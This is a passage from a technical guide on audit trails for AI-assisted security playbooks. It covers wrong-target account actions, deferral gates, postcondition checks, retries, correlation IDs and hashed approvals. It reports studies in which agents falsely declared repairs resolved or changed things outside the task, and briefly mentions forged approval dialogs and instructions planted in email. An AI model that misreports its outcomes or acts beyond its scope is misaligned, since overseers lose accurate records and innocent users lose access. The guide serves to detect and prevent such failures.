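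When a system searches for a device using a person's credentials, the results include only devices that person has permission to see. Suppose an infected laptop and a printer both match the search, but the laptop belongs to a restricted group that the person cannot see. The search returns only the printer, which looks like a unique match. The audit record should therefore include the identity used for the search, because a single result may only mean that other matches were hidden.

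The record also needs the time of the event and the time of the lookup. With both, a reviewer can tell whether the playbook searched for whoever held the identifier at the time of the attack or whoever held it when the lookup ran.

### Right tool, wrong target

Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, measured how often AI agents choose the right tool and then use it on the wrong target. They call this an entity binding failure. If t is the tool the agent used, t\* the correct tool, e the target it chose and e\* the intended target, then a failure occurs when:

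t = t\* and e ≠ e\*

A task with several targets, such as a recipient and an attachment, fails if any one of them is wrong. A test that checks only the choice of tool would count disabling Steven Morgan's account as correct, even though it is the wrong account.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) similarly distinguishes choosing an unsuitable tool from filling in a suitable tool's arguments wrongly. It also includes the case where an agent settles on one reading of a vague request and acts without asking. A resolver does something similar when it receives "S. Morgan" and picks one of several matching accounts.

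Suresh Babu and Indukuri built 60 tasks in simulated office systems covering email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. In one type of task, a user asks the agent to email Alex, but the directory contains more than one Alex. They ran each task on five models (two from Amazon's Nova family, Claude Opus and Sonnet, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3) with six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs, or 300 per method. The first four methods in the table required the agent to act, while the last two allowed it to ask a question or defer. The deferral column is calculated by subtracting completed and wrong-target runs from the total.

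| Method | What the agent worked with | Completed correctly | Wrong target | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The request, the data and all tools | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Semantic filter | Only tools related to the request | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Causal filter | Only tools needed for the next step | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Entity retrieval | A list of candidate targets | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
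| Confidence gate | An instruction to defer without a clear best candidate | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Entity-aware filter with provenance | A check on the target, plus a duty to record evidence for it | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

No agent chose the wrong tool in any run, but the researchers designed the tasks to isolate errors about the target, so this 0% is not evidence that agents always choose the right tool elsewhere. In the entity-retrieval row, showing the agent a list of candidates did not reduce its errors at all. Storing the candidate list helps a reviewer afterwards, but the agent also needs a rule for when to stop.

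The errors came from a few kinds of task:

| Type of ambiguity | Wrong-target rate in the four methods that had to act |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Several versions of a document | 0% |
| Similar customer accounts | 0% |
| Near-duplicate records | 0% |
| People or objects with the same or similar names | 20% |
| The same name in several systems | 20% |
| Target depends on a date or on which event is meant | 90–100% |
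| No unique answer exists | 92–100% |

The published percentages imply that eight tasks depended on dates or events and five had no unique answer. Those 13 tasks produced 65 of the 78 wrong actions under the direct method, so the overall rate of wrong actions, about 25%, depends heavily on how many such tasks were in the test. The researchers counted any action as wrong in the five tasks without a unique answer, since the agent could only guess.

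Name collisions are the closest match to the Morgan case. All four methods had a failure rate of exactly 20%, as would happen if one of the five models failed every time and the other four never did. A security team therefore can't treat the rate as a one-in-five chance that its own agent would pick the wrong Morgan. The researchers present the rates as diagnostic and list security administration among the areas they did not cover.

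### How the gate decides

The gate that Suresh Babu and Indukuri propose sits between the choice of tool and its execution. Each tool has a list of targets that it requires. An email tool, for example, requires a recipient but may do without an attachment. For each target, the gate collects the plausible candidates and gives each a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the reference. If s₁ is the best score and s₂ the second best, the gate accepts the best candidate only when both of these conditions hold:

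s₁ > τ

s₁ − s₂ > δ

The threshold τ rejects weak matches, and the margin δ rejects near-ties. The paper also requires enough evidence about the candidate to support the choice. It gives no values for τ or δ, so the examples below use 0.80 and 0.15, with invented scores.

| Reference | Best candidate | Runner-up | Best above 0.80? | Lead above 0.15? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "S. Morgan, who uses FIN-LT-0417" | Stephen, 0.93 | Steven, 0.35 | Yes | Yes, 0.58 | Act on 7c41 |
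| "S. Morgan" | Steven, 0.86 | Stephen, 0.84 | Yes | No, 0.02 | Stop and ask |

With only a threshold, the system would have disabled Steven's account in the second case. When the gate stops, the researchers want it to return a question that includes the relevant differences, such as "Do you mean Stephen Morgan in finance or Steven Morgan in sales?"

The margin works only if the search finds the right candidate. Suppose the directory search returns only Steven, perhaps because the searcher isn't permitted to see some accounts. A program that treats a missing runner-up as a score of zero would calculate a lead of 0.86 and disable the wrong account. The search should therefore keep every plausible candidate, and the record should show how many it returned and whether a limit cut the list short.

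### What the gate's zero cost

The two cautious methods eliminated wrong-target actions but did much less work. Safe success, defined as completing a task correctly or deferring when no unique answer exists, fell from 74% under the direct method to 40% with the confidence gate and 34.3% with the entity-aware filter.

In 300 runs with the confidence gate, the agents completed 95 tasks and deferred 205 times. Of those deferrals, 180 (60% of all runs) were on tasks that had a unique answer, and 25 were on tasks that did not. The study still reports an over-clarification rate of 0%, because that measure counts needless questions only on tasks in the "no ambiguity" category. That category excludes tasks such as one with two people called Alex and enough context to tell them apart.

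At least 127 of the gate's deferrals stopped an action that the same model had carried out correctly on the same task under the direct method. The direct method chose the wrong target in 78 runs, so the deferrals can have replaced at most 78 wrong actions.

The comparison also changes two things at once. The baselines had to act, while the gated agents could decline, so some of the improvement may come from permission to defer. Testing the direct method with that permission would have separated the two effects. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that different prompts might have made the baselines safer.

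The experiment also did not test the formula with numbers. It implemented the gate through prompts that told the model to compare candidates and hold back when unsure. The result therefore shows what five models did when told to be careful, and gives no guidance on where to set τ and δ. A team with real scores could lower the margin and accept some errors in return for fewer deferrals, but it would have to measure that tradeoff on its own alerts. It could also set a wider margin for disabling an account than for ending a session.

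The zero error count is based on the 95 runs in which the agents acted. If the true error rate were 3%, 95 independent runs would still produce no errors roughly one time in twenty. These runs were not fully independent, since the five models attempted the same tasks.

In a security operations centre, deferring to an analyst also leaves the attacker signed in until someone answers. The study does not account for that delay. Deferring is still right when the only identifier is "S. Morgan", because disabling Steven's account would also leave the attacker signed in. But an agent that deferred on two-thirds of its alerts would return most of the work to analysts, who might start approving its requests without reading them.

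### Code or model as the resolver

A playbook can leave resolution to ordinary code or to the AI agent, and many tools mix the two. One community project that mixes them lets AI agents carry out actions in Microsoft Defender. markolauren's *Model Context Protocol for Agentic SecOps* lists one tool that disables an account given its UPN and another that isolates a computer given its device ID or name. markolauren's *Response MCP Server* lists a permission for converting UPNs to user IDs among those the server needs. The agent therefore makes the important choice, which account to disable, before the code converts the UPN to an ID. If the agent supplies Steven Morgan's UPN, the code will correctly convert it to 9e02.

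One of the project's sample commands, "Isolate the compromised laptop immediately", contains no identifier, so the agent has to work out from the alerts and the conversation which laptop the analyst means.

Code that runs the same search on the same directory gives the same answer every time, so a reviewer can look up the rule, rerun it and see why it chose 9e02. Code can also be set to stop when it finds two matches, as Hogkinson recommends, and an instruction planted in an email, like those in OpenSec, cannot override that rule. However, code uses only the fields its programmer thought of. A bad rule also makes the same mistake on every alert, as happens when software merges two offices' devices because they share an address.

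A model might use context to identify someone when fixed code can't. If two people are called S. Morgan, fixed code stops, but an agent might read in the sign-in log that the suspicious session came from Stephen's usual laptop and identify him without interrupting anyone. Among the resolvable tasks in Suresh Babu and Indukuri's study, however, the models did worst on those that needed this kind of context, choosing the wrong target in 90 to 100% of the runs that depended on dates or events. Those agents had to decide in a single step. An agent that could search further might do better, though an early mistake could also spread to its later steps.

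When several agents share the job, the target's identity can also be lost as work passes between them. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents in a simulated company where each could use only its own department's tools and had to pass work to the others. They list parameter grounding, or filling in a tool's arguments with the right values, among the main bottlenecks. An agent that receives "disable S. Morgan" from another agent, without the alert's object ID, may have no way to find out which Morgan is meant.

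On this evidence, code should fetch the candidates, apply the stopping rule and compare the result with the alert. The model can propose one of the candidates and cite the log entries that support it. If its proposal differs from the account in the alert, the playbook should refer the case to an analyst, because the proposal may be an error or the investigation may have led to a second compromised account.

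### The resolution record

The record should hold enough for a reviewer to repeat the search and the choice.

| Field | What it should contain | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference | The model's exact words, and the exact string the playbook searched for | To see whether the playbook shortened or changed the reference |
| Candidates | Every match, with its permanent ID and identifying details at that time | To see whether there was a choice, and whether the right target was in the list |
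| Scores or rule | Each score with the threshold and margin, or the rule's name and version | To see why one candidate won |
| Directory queried | The system, the organisation's section of it and the identity that ran the search | To judge whether the right target could have been missing |
| Times | When the event happened and when the lookup ran | To detect identifiers that changed hands |
| Chosen permanent ID | The complete ID and its type | To identify the target even after a change of name |

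The type of ID matters because some tools accept several types in one field, and the value alone may not show a reviewer which system to look in. For example, Ping Identity, an identity software company, has a connector for Microsoft Defender whose device field accepts a Defender device ID, an Entra device ID or a DNS name (the computer's name on the network).

The record should include the identifying details because a permanent ID means nothing to a human reviewer, and the directory may no longer hold the account when they look it up. Suresh Babu and Indukuri call the evidence for a choice its provenance, and they want it to also explain why the agent rejected the other candidates. If a model made the choice, the record should also include the log entries the model cited.

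For the Morgan case, the record might look like this, with the IDs shortened:

```
alert:                A-20418
original reference:   "S. Morgan"
search string:        surname "Morgan", first name starts "S"
directory queried:    Entra ID, example.com
search run by:        svc-playbook, access to all users
event time:           10:12:44 UTC
lookup time:          10:14:32 UTC
candidates returned:  2, no limit reached
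  candidate 1:        ...9e02, Steven Morgan, sales
  candidate 2:        ...7c41, Stephen Morgan, finance
resolver:             code, resolve_user version 6
rule used:            take first result
scores:               none
chosen permanent ID:  ...9e02 (Entra object ID)
ID in alert:          ...7c41
compared with alert:  no
```

The search worked, since Stephen's account is in the list. The mistake came from the rule, which took the first result without checking for a second. The last line shows that the playbook also never compared its choice with the alert.

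## Recording what was executed and what changed

The playbook in the Morgan example has settled on one object ID, 9e02, and sends the directory a command to disable that account. The log line `disable user: success` is a poor guide to what happened next, because software uses the word "success" for at least four different facts:

1. The playbook started.
2. The target system accepted the request.
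3. The command finished.
4. The account or device is now in the intended state.

Each of the first three can be true while the next one is false.

### Four meanings of "success"

Microsoft's *Monitor the health of your automation rules and playbooks* states that "Success" in Microsoft Sentinel's health log means that a rule triggered the playbook, and that the status does not cover the results of the playbook's actions. The log entry for a manually started playbook includes a run ID and the identity that started it, but Microsoft lists no field for the account or device that the playbook acted on. To find out how the run ended, a customer has to turn on a second log in Azure Logic Apps, the service that runs the playbooks, and match the two logs by run ID.

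According to Microsoft, when a program asks Defender to isolate a computer, a successful request returns the code "201 - Created" and a record of the new action. At that point Defender has created a task, but the computer may still be on the network. Cisco's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* describes a ready-made playbook component that sends this request, checks whether the request succeeded and sets its output accordingly, but none of its listed steps checks whether the computer has been isolated.

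To get the third fact, a playbook has to query Defender again later. Microsoft's *MachineAction resource type* lists the possible statuses of a Defender action as Pending, InProgress, Succeeded, Failed, TimeOut and Cancelled. A sample record in Microsoft's *Get machineAction API* shows an isolation action created at 14:39:38 and last updated 66 seconds later, with the status "Succeeded". Palo Alto Networks' *Microsoft Defender Advanced Threat Protection Get Machine Action Status* describes a separate playbook that only polls for this status.

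A success message may contain only information the program had before it ran the command. *Automatically disable On-prem AD User using a Playbook triggered in Azure* (Inwafula, 2021) provides a script that disables an Active Directory account. The script takes an account name as input, runs the command and, if no error occurs, prints "Successfully disabled user account" followed by the same name. It does not read the account afterward, and its message does not include the ID of the account that changed.

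A command can also finish without producing the intended state. One Trend Micro product reports an isolation as "Successful" once the command has run. A Trend Micro support page lists a known issue in which isolation leaves existing network connections open, so an attacker already connected might stay connected.

Ending a user's sessions leaves a similar gap. Many applications hold an access token, which Entra ID issues for one hour by default, and a refresh token, which they exchange for a new access token. Revoking sessions cancels the refresh token, but the application may accept the access token until it expires. Microsoft explains that many browser-based applications also issue their own session tokens, which Entra ID cannot revoke. According to Microsoft's *user* reference page, revocation may take a few minutes and does not cover external users, who sign in through another organisation.

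*Microsoft Entra ID*, documentation from the automation platform Workato, describes the output of Workato's version of this action as `true` "if the user's session is revoked". A reviewer could easily take that to mean the attacker lost access immediately, when the attacker might have had another hour. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation removes most of this delay, but only in applications that support it.

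### Partial and delayed effects

Removing one person's access usually takes several changes. For a company that runs both Active Directory and Entra ID, Microsoft recommends disabling the account in Active Directory, resetting its password there twice, disabling the account in Entra ID, revoking its refresh tokens and disabling the user's devices. *Disable On-Premise Active Directory (AD) Accounts with Privileged Roles in Entra ID*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also covers the two directories separately. Each change needs its own entry in the audit trail. If a playbook completes three of these steps and the fourth fails, a single "success" or "failure" for the whole run doesn't show what access remains.

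Some changes cannot take effect until a device comes online. Red Canary's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Isolation Requests Fail* describes a customer who asked Defender to isolate an infected computer that was switched off. Defender stops retrying after three days, and the computer rejoined the network after that without being isolated. Other products keep the request open indefinitely, according to Red Canary. A reviewer who finds only an accepted request therefore needs to know which product received it and whether the request had a time limit.

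A waiting status can go out of date. Trend Micro gives an isolation task 25 minutes to 24 hours to finish, depending on the product. In one of these products, if a task to release a computer takes longer than 25 minutes, the software marks the task as queued and never updates that status. The computer could be back in use while its record still shows "queued".

### Effects that something else reverses

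Sherweb's warning that synchronisation can re-enable a disabled account also applies when a security vendor's software disables the account automatically. RocketCyber's *Why do accounts disabled by O365 remediation become re‑enabled after 30 minutes?* explains that its software disables the account in Entra ID, but in many companies Active Directory's settings take precedence. The next synchronisation overwrites the change and re-enables the account. The default interval is 30 minutes, and RocketCyber cannot override it.

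The lasting fix is to disable the account in Active Directory. That change then syncs to Entra ID, but account status does not sync in the other direction, according to an IBM support note. The record should name the directory that the command changed, because the same command has a lasting effect in Active Directory and a temporary one in Entra ID.

This also affects when to check. Suppose a playbook disables the account at a random point in a 30-minute synchronisation cycle. A check one minute later has a 1 in 30 chance of coming after the next synchronisation. Otherwise, the check shows a disabled account, which the synchronisation then re-enables. A second check after 35 minutes would normally catch the reversal.

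Other reversals are deliberate. Defender's automatic device isolation is time-limited, and operators can release a device sooner, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft Defender can now automatically isolate compromised devices during active attacks*. An entry for such an action should include its planned end as well as its start, so that a reviewer can tell an expected release from one caused by an attacker or a faulty script.

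### Postconditions

A postcondition is a testable statement of what must be true after an action if it worked. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, give a formal version. Let a be the action, r the response that the agent receives, S the state of the outside system before the action and S′ the state after it. Most agent software assumes that r accurately describes the change from S to S′. Mansoor and colleagues instead define success by a function of the state alone:

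C(S′) = 1 if every expected effect of a is present in S′, and 0 otherwise

The response r does not appear in the formula. For an agent that records an invoice, their postcondition has three parts joined by "and" (∧):

C(S′) = [row exists] ∧ [row's invoice ID = a's invoice ID] ∧ [row's amount = a's amount]

A check that tests only the first part would pass a half-written row. A security team has to write these conditions by hand for each kind of action because software cannot infer them from the command.

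The check can return true, false or unknown. Unknown matters because large systems keep several copies of their data, and a reading taken just after a change may come from a copy that has not received it yet. It also suits application sessions that Entra ID can neither end nor inspect. In such cases, "unknown until 11:15" is a more accurate entry than "contained" or "failed".

### Checking before a retry

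Mansoor and colleagues designed their check for timeouts. If a command reaches the server and the reply gets lost, the agent sees an error although the change has happened. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, describes the problem as two states that look the same to the agent:

O(committed) = O(not committed)

Here O is what the agent can observe. Retrying is right if the earlier attempt failed, but may duplicate the change if it succeeded. The agent cannot work out which happened by reasoning alone, so it needs more information or a command that is safe to repeat.

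Disabling an account is safe to repeat because the account stays disabled, but a second password reset invalidates a password that the help desk may already have given to the user. A reviewer can't assume that two resets in a log mean an accidental retry, because Microsoft recommends resetting the password twice. The record has to show whether the second command was a planned step or a repeat of the first.

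Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool call. After an unclear response, the wrapper checks the postcondition and retries only if the change is missing. They compared an agent using the wrapper with one that retried without checking. Both agents used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite to activate customers or record invoices in a simulated business system. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed readings, partial changes and conflicts with other programs. At the highest of three fault levels, the chance of a timeout was 35%. Each figure below comes from 25 runs, for 300 runs in total.

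| Task | Fault level | Task success, retry only | Task success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, retry only | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
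| Record invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The wrapper reduced duplicates in all six rows, but with so few runs the reduction was statistically significant in only four. The invoice rows matter most for an audit trail. At the high fault level, the agent without the wrapper reached the right final state in 96% of runs but duplicated a change in 76% of them, so a record of the final state alone would have missed nearly all of those duplicates.

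A separate test on the customer task compared the wrapper with a version that checked but never retried. The version without retries did slightly better, with about 80% success against 72%, and created fewer duplicates. In a containment action, though, giving up after a failed check leaves the attacker signed in, so the playbook would have to pass the case to an analyst.

The wrapper would also miss the Morgan case, because it checks the state only when the response is ambiguous and accepts a plain "success" from the tool. Mansoor and colleagues note that a partial change can come with a success code, so a security team would need to run the check after every response.

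Retries also go wrong without injected faults. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) replayed recorded runs in which an agent's own code had failed partway through a series of changes and the agent had then tried again. They could judge the result in 143 cases where the database confirmed that some changes had already gone through. The second attempt did harm in 30 of these, which gives an estimated rate of 24.6% after weighting for how they drew the sample. Twenty duplicated an effect, four deleted user data and six made a new, incorrect change, such as ordering the wrong product. Almost all the cases involved a shopping application, and most of the models were older, such as GPT-4o and gpt-oss-20b, so the rate is weak evidence about current security agents.

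The usual protection against duplicates is an idempotency key, a label on each request that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat and ignore it. In a pilot with 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov let the model choose the keys. Harm did not noticeably fall, because the model gave repeats of the same operation new keys. Keys calculated from the content of the call would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases, but they would also have matched legitimate repeats. For example, if a directory synchronisation re-enabled a disabled account and a security playbook sent the same disable command again, a system using content-based keys might return the stored "success" and leave the account enabled.

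Content-based keys would not have fully covered any of the six cases that involved a wrong new change. Disabling Steven Morgan's account is this kind of error, because the playbook sends the command once and it works.

### Do checks make the final report more accurate?

An agent often writes the last line of a case, and Wang measured how much a postcondition check improves that line. The experiment kept the task, system, fault and model the same and changed only what the tools offered the agent. In the relevant tests, the tool falsely reported success when the requested state did not hold, or failure when it did.

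Giving the agent a way to verify the state reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.1 to 37.5. The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Reduction in incorrect final claims |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.9 points |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 35.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing from the check because its cautious reporting already avoided these errors. In a smaller test, where the tool had completed only part of a change but reported more, verification improved the three models' final claims by 51.9 points on average. Wang created every fault on purpose, so the figures measure how much a check helps when a response is false, not how often security tools return false responses.

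Checking the account's state and storing the reading is useful whichever model writes the final report, even a cautious one. Without the stored reading, a reviewer has only the report to rely on, and the next version of the model may produce different reports.

### How long a check has to hold

A check can be accurate and still mislead if it runs at the wrong moment. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested agents that repair faults in running business software. For a stress test, they modified one task so that an outside process the agent could not reach reintroduced the database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. They ran one agent configuration 17 times on this version and 17 times on the normal one.

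On the normal version, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly every time. On the modified version, it reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 runs. Each false report followed a test write to the database that succeeded in the brief interval before the fault returned. Fu and colleagues' verifier rejected all 11 reports because it monitored the system for longer. Because the task was designed to be impossible, they present the result as evidence about the verifier, not about how agents usually behave.

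The main benchmark, whose examples are less artificial, produced 1,948 failures that Fu and colleagues classified. In 782 of them, the repair held when the agent declared it finished but did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger. In 756, including some of those 782, the agent declared success while the service was still outside its normal range. Of the runs in which the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, only 59% passed. Some of the others failed because a backlog or damaged records remained after the cause was gone, much as an attacker's access token can still work after the account is disabled.

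Their verifier observes the system for 180 seconds under fresh traffic and restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger to see whether the repair holds. Three minutes would be too short to confirm that an account stays disabled, because a synchronisation may re-enable it half an hour later. A security team can adapt the method by listing whatever could undo each action, such as a synchronisation or a timed release, and checking again after the slowest of them has had time to run.

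### When the check passes on the wrong account

None of this would catch the Morgan error by itself. The obvious postcondition for the playbook's command is:

C₁ = [account 9e02 is disabled]

Steven Morgan's account is disabled, so C₁ is true. It would still be true after 35 minutes, after a restart, or when read by a separate program. The fault is in the source of the expected value. In the invoice formula, the check compares the row with the invoice ID in the action itself, a. If the action contains the wrong ID, the check finds a match for that wrong ID and passes.

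Cisco's *Microsoft Entra ID* workflow for disabling users takes the ID of the first match, so a check on that ID would pass even if it was the wrong account.

A second postcondition has to start from the alert:

C₂ = [account 7c41 is disabled] ∧ [7c41's sessions have ended]

C₂ is false because the attacker is still signed in as Stephen. Trofimov and Novikov reach the same conclusion from their shopping cases and recommend that monitoring compare the state with the task instead of searching for repeated calls.

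C₂ can pass by coincidence. If an analyst had already disabled Stephen's account by hand and all his sessions had ended, C₂ would be true and Steven would still have lost his access. The playbook therefore also needs a check on scope:

C₃ = [no account outside the alert changed]

Fu and colleagues' verifier includes a rule like this, and 448 of the failures they classified involved a change that was not on the task's list of permitted changes. In the Morgan case, C₃ is false regardless of what happened to Stephen's account.

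C₃ would also fail on a correct action against a second compromised account, so an analyst would have to add that account and the evidence for it to the case before the check could pass. This takes some time, but it leaves a reason in the record for every account that was not in the alert. All three checks also depend on the alert, so if it was a false alarm, as in the April 2025 lockouts, they will pass for an action against an innocent user.

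### The outcome record

To run these checks and let a reviewer repeat them, the record needs the following fields.

| Field | What it should contain | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request as sent | The full command, with the permanent ID, the directory it went to, and whether it was a retry | To see what the system was asked to do, and how many times |
| Response as received | The code and text, or "none" after a timeout | To tell acceptance from completion |
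| Times | When the request left, when the response arrived and when each reading took place | To judge whether a check ran too early |
| State before | The relevant settings of the target and of the account in the alert | To see whether the command changed anything, and what to restore |
| State after | The same settings, read again at least once after any likely reversal | To establish the verified outcome |
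| Reader | The program or person that read the state, and the system they read it from | To tell a fresh reading from a repeated status message |
| Reversal | Any planned end, and what undid the change and when | To find out how long the effect lasted |

If the record omits an account's state before the action, a reviewer cannot tell whether the playbook disabled the account or it was already disabled. An administrator who later undoes a wrong action could also re-enable an account that the company had closed for another reason.

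For the Morgan case, the company could have stored this record, again with invented details:

```
alert:              A-20418
request sent:       set accountEnabled = false on ...9e02
directory:          Entra ID, example.com
attempt:            1
request time:       10:14:33 UTC
response:           204, no content
response time:      10:14:33 UTC
reported status:    success
state before:       ...9e02 enabled
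                    ...7c41 enabled
state after:        ...9e02 disabled
                    ...7c41 enabled, sessions not revoked
read at:            10:15:03 UTC
read by:            svc-verify, from Entra ID
C1, target disabled:            true
C2, alert account contained:    false
C3, no other account changed:   false
next reading due:   10:50:00 UTC
reversal:           none so far
```

The reported status is "success", as in the original log line. But thirty seconds after the command, two of the three checks have failed, early enough for an analyst to disable Stephen's account, revoke his sessions and restore Steven's access.

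## Joining recommendation, identity, approval and outcome in one record

In the Morgan example, the company can store what the model recommended, how the playbook chose 9e02 and what changed in the directory. The model service, the automation platform and the directory usually write separate records, as does the device tool when a playbook isolates a computer. A reviewer can follow the case from the alert to the outcome only if each record contains something that links it to the others.

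### One ID from the alert onwards

A correlation ID is a shared value that lets a reviewer join records from different systems as one event. The SIEM should create it when it raises the alert, because every later step follows from the alert. Each system writes the ID in its own log and passes it with its request to the next system. The alert number, A-20418, could serve as the correlation ID, but some systems expect their own ID format. In that case, the SIEM can create a separate ID and store it beside the alert number.

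The correlation ID groups the records but doesn't show which event caused which. To show that, each event needs its own ID and the ID of its parent, the event that caused it. The alert is the parent of the recommendation, the recommendation is the parent of the directory lookup, and so on. One decision can also have several children, for example when a playbook disables an account, revokes its sessions and suspends the same person's Okta account. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a single evidence record that ties each decision to all the changes made under it. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source system for tracing requests through software, links events with trace IDs and parent IDs in the same way.

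These links would not reveal the Morgan error, because every event in the case has the same correlation ID even though the alert is about Stephen and the command disables Steven. Each stage should also record the alert's permanent ID, 7c41, next to the ID that the stage used. A reviewer or a program can then detect the mismatch from any single record after the lookup.

Several proposals for such records are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards. One of them, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), has the user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, without a central recorder. They also pass along a shared context containing a trace identifier, references to earlier events and the acting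 identity. W3C Trace Context, a web standard for passing trace identifiers between programs, could carry part of this context, but Kuehlewind and Birkholz note that it would need extra fields for identity, delegation and authorization.

They also want each service to record the request as it arrived, instead of relying on the agent's account. The directory's entry would then contain 9e02 regardless of what the playbook logged. This would also expose changes that software makes to a call before it reaches the tool. Yang and colleagues found such changes in some agents' shell commands.

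Formats use the word "parent" differently. In the draft *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), the field `parent_record_id` holds the ID of the previous record in the session, whatever that record was about. It gives the order of events, and a separate field links a tool's response to the call that produced it. Suppose an agent recommends disabling S. Morgan's account, looks up something for another case and then calls the directory to disable the account. A program that treated `parent_record_id` as the cause would attribute the disabling to the other case.

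### When one system drops the ID

Some systems do not accept an ID from outside. A directory, for example, may label its log entries only with request IDs it creates itself. The playbook can keep the link by storing the directory's request ID next to the correlation ID. Otherwise, the reviewer has to match the records another way.

| System that drops the ID | What the reviewer can no longer show | Best remaining link |
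|---|---|---|
| Model service | Which model output led to the command | The text of the recommendation, if the playbook also stored it |
| Automation platform | That the recommendation and the command belong to one case | Target ID and time |
| Directory | That this playbook run made the change | Target ID, acting identity and time |
| Device tool | Which alert led to an isolation that took effect days later | The action ID that the tool returned when it accepted the request |

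The automation platform is the worst place to lose the ID, because it is where a name is resolved to an object ID. If the playbook had chosen the right account, a reviewer could still join the alert to the disable command, since both would contain 7c41. But the playbook chose the wrong account, so the command contains 9e02 instead, and a search for either object ID finds only one of the two records. Matching by target therefore fails for wrong-target actions, which reviewers most need to find.

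Matching by time alone is unreliable in a busy organisation. Suppose a company runs 1,000 automated actions a day at random times, and the reviewer looks for directory entries within 30 seconds before or after the playbook's command. The chance that at least one unrelated action falls in that 60-second window is:

1 − e^(−1,000 × 60 / 86,400) ≈ 50%

If the reviewer can narrow the window to two seconds either side, the chance falls to about 4.5%. The acting identity may not separate the remaining candidates, because every playbook may run under the same service account. Adding the target's ID from the command removes nearly all the ambiguity, except when a playbook repeats a command on the same target account. In that case, the only reliable way to tell the commands apart is to give each attempt its own event ID.

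### When clocks disagree

Narrow time windows work only if the systems' clocks agree. In the Morgan case, the model finished its output at 10:14:31 and the playbook sent its command at 10:14:33. If the directory's clock were 40 seconds slow, the directory would log the disabling at about 10:13:53. A reviewer who sorted the records by time would conclude that someone had disabled Steven's account before the model recommended anything. Parent IDs preserve the correct order even when the timestamps are wrong.

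Sharif recommends comparing an agent's timestamps with those in the responses from outside tools. The same comparison can measure the error. Let t₁ be the time when the playbook sent the request and t₂ the time when it received the response, both by the playbook's clock, and let D be the time that the directory wrote in its log. The directory must have logged the change between t₁ and t₂, so its clock differs from the playbook's by an amount between:

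D − t₂ and D − t₁

The playbook recorded its request at 10:14:33.1 and the response at 10:14:33.6, while the directory's entry is timestamped 10:13:53.4, so the directory's clock is between 39.7 and 40.2 seconds slow. The reviewer can then correct the timestamps of the directory's other entries from around that time. This calculation requires both of the playbook's times, so one timestamp per action is not enough.

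Strict log formats can cause false alarms when clocks disagree. Sharif's draft requires that timestamps within a session never go backwards and treats a failed check as a critical integrity error. If two components with different clocks write to the same session, a reviewer may have to rule out a slow clock before suspecting tampering.

A wrong clock can also cause an action against the wrong target. If an alert's timestamp is a few minutes off and the IP address was reassigned during those minutes, a search for the laptop that held the address during the attack returns the wrong laptop.

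### Approval of an exact target

If a person has to approve an action, the approval belongs in the same chain, between the lookup and the command. An analyst who approves "Disable S. Morgan?" before the lookup has approved a name that fits two people. After the lookup, the approval screen can show the account that the playbook will actually disable:

```
Action:            disable account
Target:            Steven Morgan, sales, ...9e02
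Account in alert:  Stephen Morgan, finance, ...7c41
Same account:      NO
```

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies software that checks an agent's actions before they run. When an action needs approval, the software must hold it until the approver decides and must make the full context available. Errico recommends refusing the action if nobody answers in time. The paper also cites research in which attackers forged approval dialogs, so that the person saw one action and the software ran another.

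To prevent such a switch, the approval can include a hash of the exact action and target:

h = SHA-256(action, target ID, directory, correlation ID, expiry time)

Just before sending the command, the playbook recomputes the hash from the values it is about to use. It proceeds only if the result equals h and the approval has not expired. Suppose an analyst approves disabling 7c41, and the playbook then repeats its name search and gets 9e02. The new hash differs from the approved one, so the approval is no longer valid and the playbook has to request a new one.

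For the hashes to match, the two programs must arrange the values in exactly the same form, because even an extra space changes the hash. If the action covers several accounts, the hash must cover the complete list. The approval system should sign the hash, since otherwise anyone who can edit the approval could compute a new hash. Each approval should work only once. Otherwise, after an administrator restored an account, someone could reuse the old approval to disable it again.

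*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) describes a similar mechanism. Before an action, the software signs a record called a Permit, which contains a hash of the authorized request. Afterwards, a Closure Record holds a hash of the request the software sent. If the two hashes match, the software sent the request it had authorized.

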